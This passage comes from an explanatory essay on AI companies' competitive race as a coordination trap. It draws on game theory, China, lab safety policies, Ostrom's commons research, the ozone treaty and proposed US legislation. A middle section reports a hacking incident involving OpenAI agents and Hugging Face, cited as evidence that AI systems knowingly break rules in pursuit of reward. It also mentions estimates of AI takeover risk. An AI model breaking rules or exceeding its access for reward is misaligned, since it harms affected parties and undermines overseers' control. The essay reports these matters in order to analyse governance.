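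How well the prisoner's dilemma fits also depends on what the companies are racing to do. Releasing an undertested chatbot in 2023 carried almost no risk of killing the people who released it, so the dilemma describes that race fairly well. Grace's objection concerns machines that might kill everyone. Boeree uses "Moloch" for both races, but when she told The Last Invention that the contest for superintelligence was about "who can go off the cliff the fastest", she was describing a race that nobody should want to win. Anyone who joins it is making a mistake, unless they think disaster is unlikely. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the companies to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. The horses may hold treasure or soldiers, and a city can't tell which from seeing other cities pull theirs in.

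The usual reply, which Grace described in TIME, is that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one may decide everybody's future. Her friends add that even a small chance of surviving makes it important who wins. Grace answers with a model in which safety research also helps the other side. In one version, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival does no safety work, and half the benefit of your safety work carries over to the rival. Your best choice is still to put all your effort into safety and give up on winning. This result depends heavily on the model's settings, as Grace admits, and a rival might ignore the research. But it shows that a reckless opponent isn't enough to justify speeding up.

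### Is China racing?

Boeree's 2023 complaint was about companies, but in American politics the rival described as reckless is usually China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first. OpenAI has also used the race with China to argue against copyright rules.

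Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, challenged this story in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the claim that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals.

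Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how the industry used the story of a race to lobby for lighter regulation and military partnerships. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, Boeree was right to focus on the companies. The trap would be mainly among them, most of them under one government, and their leaders would have a weaker excuse when they say that someone else will build the technology anyway.

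Not everyone agrees. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. *China won't win the AI race* points out that a government may want to race for a gradual economic and military advantage even with no hope of permanent dominance. It still treats the general case for racing as sloppy and racing itself as deeply regrettable. China's public statements are also weak evidence of what it might be doing in secret.

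Rendall and colleagues take a middle position, that China doesn't yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first but may feel forced to try if Americans keep insisting there is a race. The US government has been inconsistent. President Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet the government had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

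Boeree accepts that there is a geopolitical race. On The Last Invention, she said if there were no other option, she would rather the United States won, because she values personal freedom. But she doubted anybody could win under current conditions, and wanted both governments to exhaust diplomacy first.

### The companies since 2023

The interviewer on The Last Invention pointed out that many AI companies spend billions of dollars on safety although no regulation forces them to, and that many publish their findings. The philosopher William MacAskill, the episode's other main guest, took great hope from this and from a statement, signed by the heads of the leading labs, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But he thought these steps were very far from sufficient.

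None of this shows that the companies have escaped the trap. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams give up the safety measures that slow them down, and a company can spend billions on research without delaying a release. If a company gave up its lead for a year to prevent a harm that fell only on outsiders, that would be strong evidence against Boeree's argument.

The leaders' own estimates of the danger make their behaviour harder to explain. Amodei and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. If they also think disaster is more than 9 times as bad as winning is good, they should want to stop, provided their rivals stop too. The fact that they carry on would then suggest that they don't trust each other to stop, though it could equally mean that they value winning much more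 highly than this assumes.

Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy as well. Secrecy might not help much, despite Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. If rivals can no longer see each other's best models, their situation shifts from the bottom row of the table towards the middle one. That reduces the chance of disaster from 42% to 33% with two teams, but makes almost no difference with five.

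Boeree's warning about agents, AI systems that take actions on their own, has held up well. In November 2025 she asked listeners to imagine the same hasty releases two years later, with models that could act on the internet unsupervised. Less than a year after she said this, OpenAI and the evaluation group METR published reports on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. Rendall and colleagues cite the reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident supports her fears about what the technology can do, but competition may not have caused it.

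Her judgement of the people involved has softened. In 2025 she still wanted pressure on those with the most power, but said they deserved some sympathy because they were trapped. She did not repeat the charge that they had chosen to be. Her examples of premature releases now included an image generator from Google, DeepMind's parent company.

The leaders had been warned about the race. On the same podcast, FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark read out a principle that Altman and Amodei had both signed years earlier, which asks teams developing AI to cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. The companies gave up nothing by signing and faced no penalty for breaking their word, and Tegmark said that competition had since compromised nearly all the principles on that list.

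## Ways out: restraint, rules and new institutions

Signing a list of principles doesn't change anyone's incentives. On Clearer Thinking in November 2023, Boeree described two ways to do better. Somebody can redesign the game so that its incentives stop producing the bad outcome, or the players can all recognize what they are doing and make a small personal sacrifice for the good of the whole. For a problem the size of clickbait, she called both "equally impossible, frankly".

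Redesigning the game can mean several things, which work in different ways:

| What changes | In the stadium | Among AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| What players value | People mind blocking the view behind them | Leaders refuse to build what they think is too dangerous |
| The payoffs | The venue fines anyone who stands | Developers pay for the harm their models do |
| What players can verify | Everyone can see who is standing | Outside evaluators work inside the companies |
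| Who makes the rules | The crowd hands the job to stewards | A regulator or a treaty replaces company promises |

Boeree puts a lot of hope in values. Her examples are the spreading belief that slavery was wrong and the concern for animals that came before animal welfare laws. She also praises gossip, which helped early tribes identify and expel selfish members. But the threat of expulsion changes people's incentives, so it can restrain them without making them less selfish. Slavery is also a mixed example because, as Greenberg pointed out, ending it in the United States took force.

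Verification alone doesn't get the stadium crowd to sit down, because they can already see each other and they stand anyway. In a stag hunt it could be enough, because each player wants to do what the others do. Greenberg's example of a tool for such cases is Kickstarter, which charges backers only if enough of them pledge. If AI companies are in a stag hunt, letting them check on each other might be enough to slow them down, but if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, somebody also has to change the payoffs.

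### A fine for standing up

Suppose the venue fines people for standing and catches everyone who does it.

| | Everyone else sits | Everyone else stands |
|---|---|---|
| **You sit** | 0 | −5 |
| **You stand, no fine** | 3 | −2 |
| **You stand, fine of 2** | 1 | −4 |
| **You stand, fine of 4** | −1 | −6 |

To keep people seated, the fine has to be above 3, which is what a person gains by standing. With a fine of 4, sitting is better whatever the others do, so everyone sits and nobody pays. With a fine of 2, everyone still stands, and each person ends up with −4 instead of the −2 they would get with no fine, unless the venue gives the money back. If the stewards catch only one offender in ten, the fine has to be above 30.

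Whoever sets the fine therefore needs to know roughly what people gain by breaking the rule. An ordinary fine would be far too small to deter a company that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars. A fine is also collected after the event, so it is useless against a disaster that nobody survives. Rules against such a disaster have to stop the dangerous act beforehand.

Enforcement costs money. If everyone in a crowd of 1,001 sits down, the total benefit is 2,002, which might pay for a lot of stewards. But each person benefits whether or not they contribute, so each would rather let the others pay, and funding the stewards becomes another trap.

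The stewards need watching as well. Someone who would not risk a fine of 4 to gain 3 would pay a steward 2 for permission to stand. If the steward sells enough permissions, the whole crowd will be standing again.

### Gardeners and neighbours

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander proposes to end destructive competition with a power so strong that it has no competitors. He calls a place sheltered from this competition a garden. A government can tend one inside its borders, but it still has to compete with other governments. He concludes that only a "Gardener" over everything would be safe from this competition, and he hopes that a superintelligent AI that shares human values will fill that role.

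A Gardener would settle who sets the fine and who collects it. But it would make the problem of overseeing the enforcer as bad as possible, because nobody could correct it if its values turned out to be slightly wrong. Someone would also have to build it, and anyone who believes that the first superintelligence will rule forever has a strong reason to race to build it first.

Boeree is warier of concentrated power. On Clearer Thinking, she mentioned the view that Moloch ends in a one-party state, and said that a dystopian dictatorship would probably have arisen through Moloch, since ruthless people gather power fastest. She expects the most robust coordination to be partly central and partly decentralised.

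The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who managed shared resources without a central authority. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990), which Hear This Idea lists as further reading for its interview with Boeree, describes about a hundred fishers at Alanya in Turkey. By the early 1970s they were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best spots. After years of trial and error, they agreed on a list of named spots and drew lots for them each September. Each boat then moved one spot east every day until January, and one spot west every day after that, so everyone got a turn at the best places. Enforcing the rules took almost no effort, because a fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would be there to defend it, and the others would help because they wanted their own turns respected.

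Ostrom found that the arrangements that lasted tended to have clear membership, rules the members helped write, monitors who answered to the members, and penalties that started small.

The leading AI companies have some of these advantages, since there are only a handful of them and they deal with each other constantly. But the fishers of Alanya suffered from their own quarrels, while the harm from a reckless AI company may fall on billions of people who have no say in its rules. The companies could agree on a level of risk that suits only themselves. Competition law may also stand in the way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The fishers also knew they would meet again next season and could punish anyone who had cheated. If the first superintelligence gives its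 owner lasting control, the other companies will have no later chance to punish that owner for cheating.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

Boeree's main evidence that the world can escape a trap is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty on CFCs. These cheap gases, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty, and they have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls.

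Conditions favored the treaty. Boeree mentions the most important one, that manufacturers found other ways to make the same products. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that American officials expected the benefits to the United States to far exceed the costs even if it acted alone. The United States, the biggest player, therefore hardly faced a prisoner's dilemma.

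Other countries had more reason to stay out, but the treaty changed their payoffs. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and from the early 1990s a fund helped poorer members pay to switch away from the chemicals. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions made joining worthwhile once enough others had joined. That makes the prisoner's dilemma much more like a stag hunt.

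Outsiders could also detect cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

AI shares one of these conditions. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could restrict trade with countries that refuse to join. But superintelligence has no safe substitute that promises the same profits and power, and experts disagree about the danger far more than they did about ozone by the late 1980s. Large data centres are hard to hide, but nobody can tell from the air what is running in them.

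Nuclear weapons are a closer match on secrecy. Boeree notes that the world's stockpile has fallen from about 60,000 to about 12,000, and she praises Argentina for withdrawing from the nuclear arms race at some risk to itself. Argentina acted together with its rival Brazil, though. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency, and inspectors from each have checked the other's nuclear plants ever since.

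Boeree is also excited by zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Greenberg had heard of a proposal to use related methods to confirm that an object is a real warhead without giving away its design. An AI company might one day prove in a similar way that a training run followed the rules, but proving that there was no second, secret run would be much harder.

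### The race to the top

WinWin, Boeree's opposite of Moloch, allows competition as long as people compete for something worth having. On Clearer Thinking, she imagined social media platforms competing to explain complicated subjects well. Greenberg suggested that a platform could occasionally ask users whether their time had been well spent. Boeree first thought that worse platforms would outcompete it, but she hoped that users were now aware enough of the problem to reward it.

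In her 2023 TED talk, Boeree applied the idea to AI. She called for leaders willing to flip Moloch's playbook and for companies to compete over safety, with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an early step. When she posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who works on AI alignment and game theory approved of nearly all of it but doubted this part, because leaders who stopped playing the game might get fired. The commenter guessed that the most important factor is how much leaders would lose by stopping, perhaps together with their willingness to stop.

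Events at OpenAI give the objection some support. The board fired Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour rather than over the pace of development. Almost all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days he was back and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. Even a board with formal control may be unable to impose a decision that employees and investors strongly oppose.

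Amodei claims that the race to the top makes being careful less of a competitive disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This would change companies' incentives without any regulator. It works best for practices that recruits or customers notice, and that a company can adopt without falling behind.

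He also admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standard of safety is woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the first race justifies the second.

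### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, and the original wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models."

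The hoped-for race to the top partly happened. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy after two and a half years and reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such frameworks. The policy also led Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. But the capability levels proved hard to measure, the American government had moved slowly, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

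Anthropic therefore rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the unconditional promise. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason: if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. One is when it has a significant lead, like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who can be careful without losing the lead. The other is when every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, which is where the trap causes harm.

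The reasoning is sound if the company is right about its rivals, but the old promise was valuable because it didn't depend on them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. That belief is itself harmful in a stag hunt, because players cooperate only when they expect others to do the same.

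The new promise soon faced a test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told regulators on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, judging by the models it expected to build rather than those it had. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic probably lacks the clear lead that would oblige it to delay.

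Anthropic still delayed: on 30 November, Amodei announced that the main training of its next generation of models would start in January instead of November, or later if security and alignment weren't good enough. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It would also wait 14 days before using any model that advanced the frontier to help build the next one.

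Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened. This counts a little against the fear that careful leaders will lose their jobs. But rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough had circulated all weekend, and six weeks is a modest sacrifice. Anthropic was also speeding up. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

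### Letters, inspectors and laws

FLI's open letter of March 2023 asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the labs refused. The letter appealed to the labs' values and left it to others to change the rules and incentives they compete under. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading lab paused and no government stepped in. Elon Musk signed, then announced a new AI company that July.

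Amodei still thinks a pause "made little sense back then", because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. But governments could have used a pause to train the inspectors and write the laws that he now wants.

By 2026 many people inside AI companies were asking for a way to slow down. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* discusses a request from 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies for the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman, shaken by the Hugging Face hack, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

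Companies have made the most progress on letting outsiders check what they do. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

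METR has already shown some independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed a warning threshold that Anthropic said they hadn't. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that there were redactions. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. It can warn of danger but can't stop a training run, and two companies can learn little about a third from its reports on them.

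A law could bind every company in the country at once. Three proposals were before members of the US Congress in early December 2026, as Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet*, and none had passed. All three would change who makes the rules by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Each also adds something different:

| Proposal | What it adds | Part of the game |
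|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Mainly what players can verify |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | The option to release early |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Verification, payoffs and permitted speed |

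Requiring approval before release wouldn't by itself slow a company that uses an unreleased model to build the next one. Amodei wants the law to cover that use too, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. Liability resembles the stadium fine and has the same weakness, because a company can't pay more than it owns. The SAFE AI Act would change the game more than the other proposals, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and leads in the race last only a few months.

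Regulators would also have to decide how much risk to allow. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a maximum that outside assessors would enforce, and gives the example of 1% existential risk per company per month. A company that used its full allowance every month would run a risk of about 11% over a year, and three such companies would together run a risk of about 30% if their risks were independent.

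No American law can bind China. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would help each government see what the other is dealing with. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a broader "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and checks would change what countries can verify about each other, but they wouldn't change the payoffs unless members also agreed on a penalty for cheating. The ozone treaty also began modestly. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research but made no binding cuts, and they agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.
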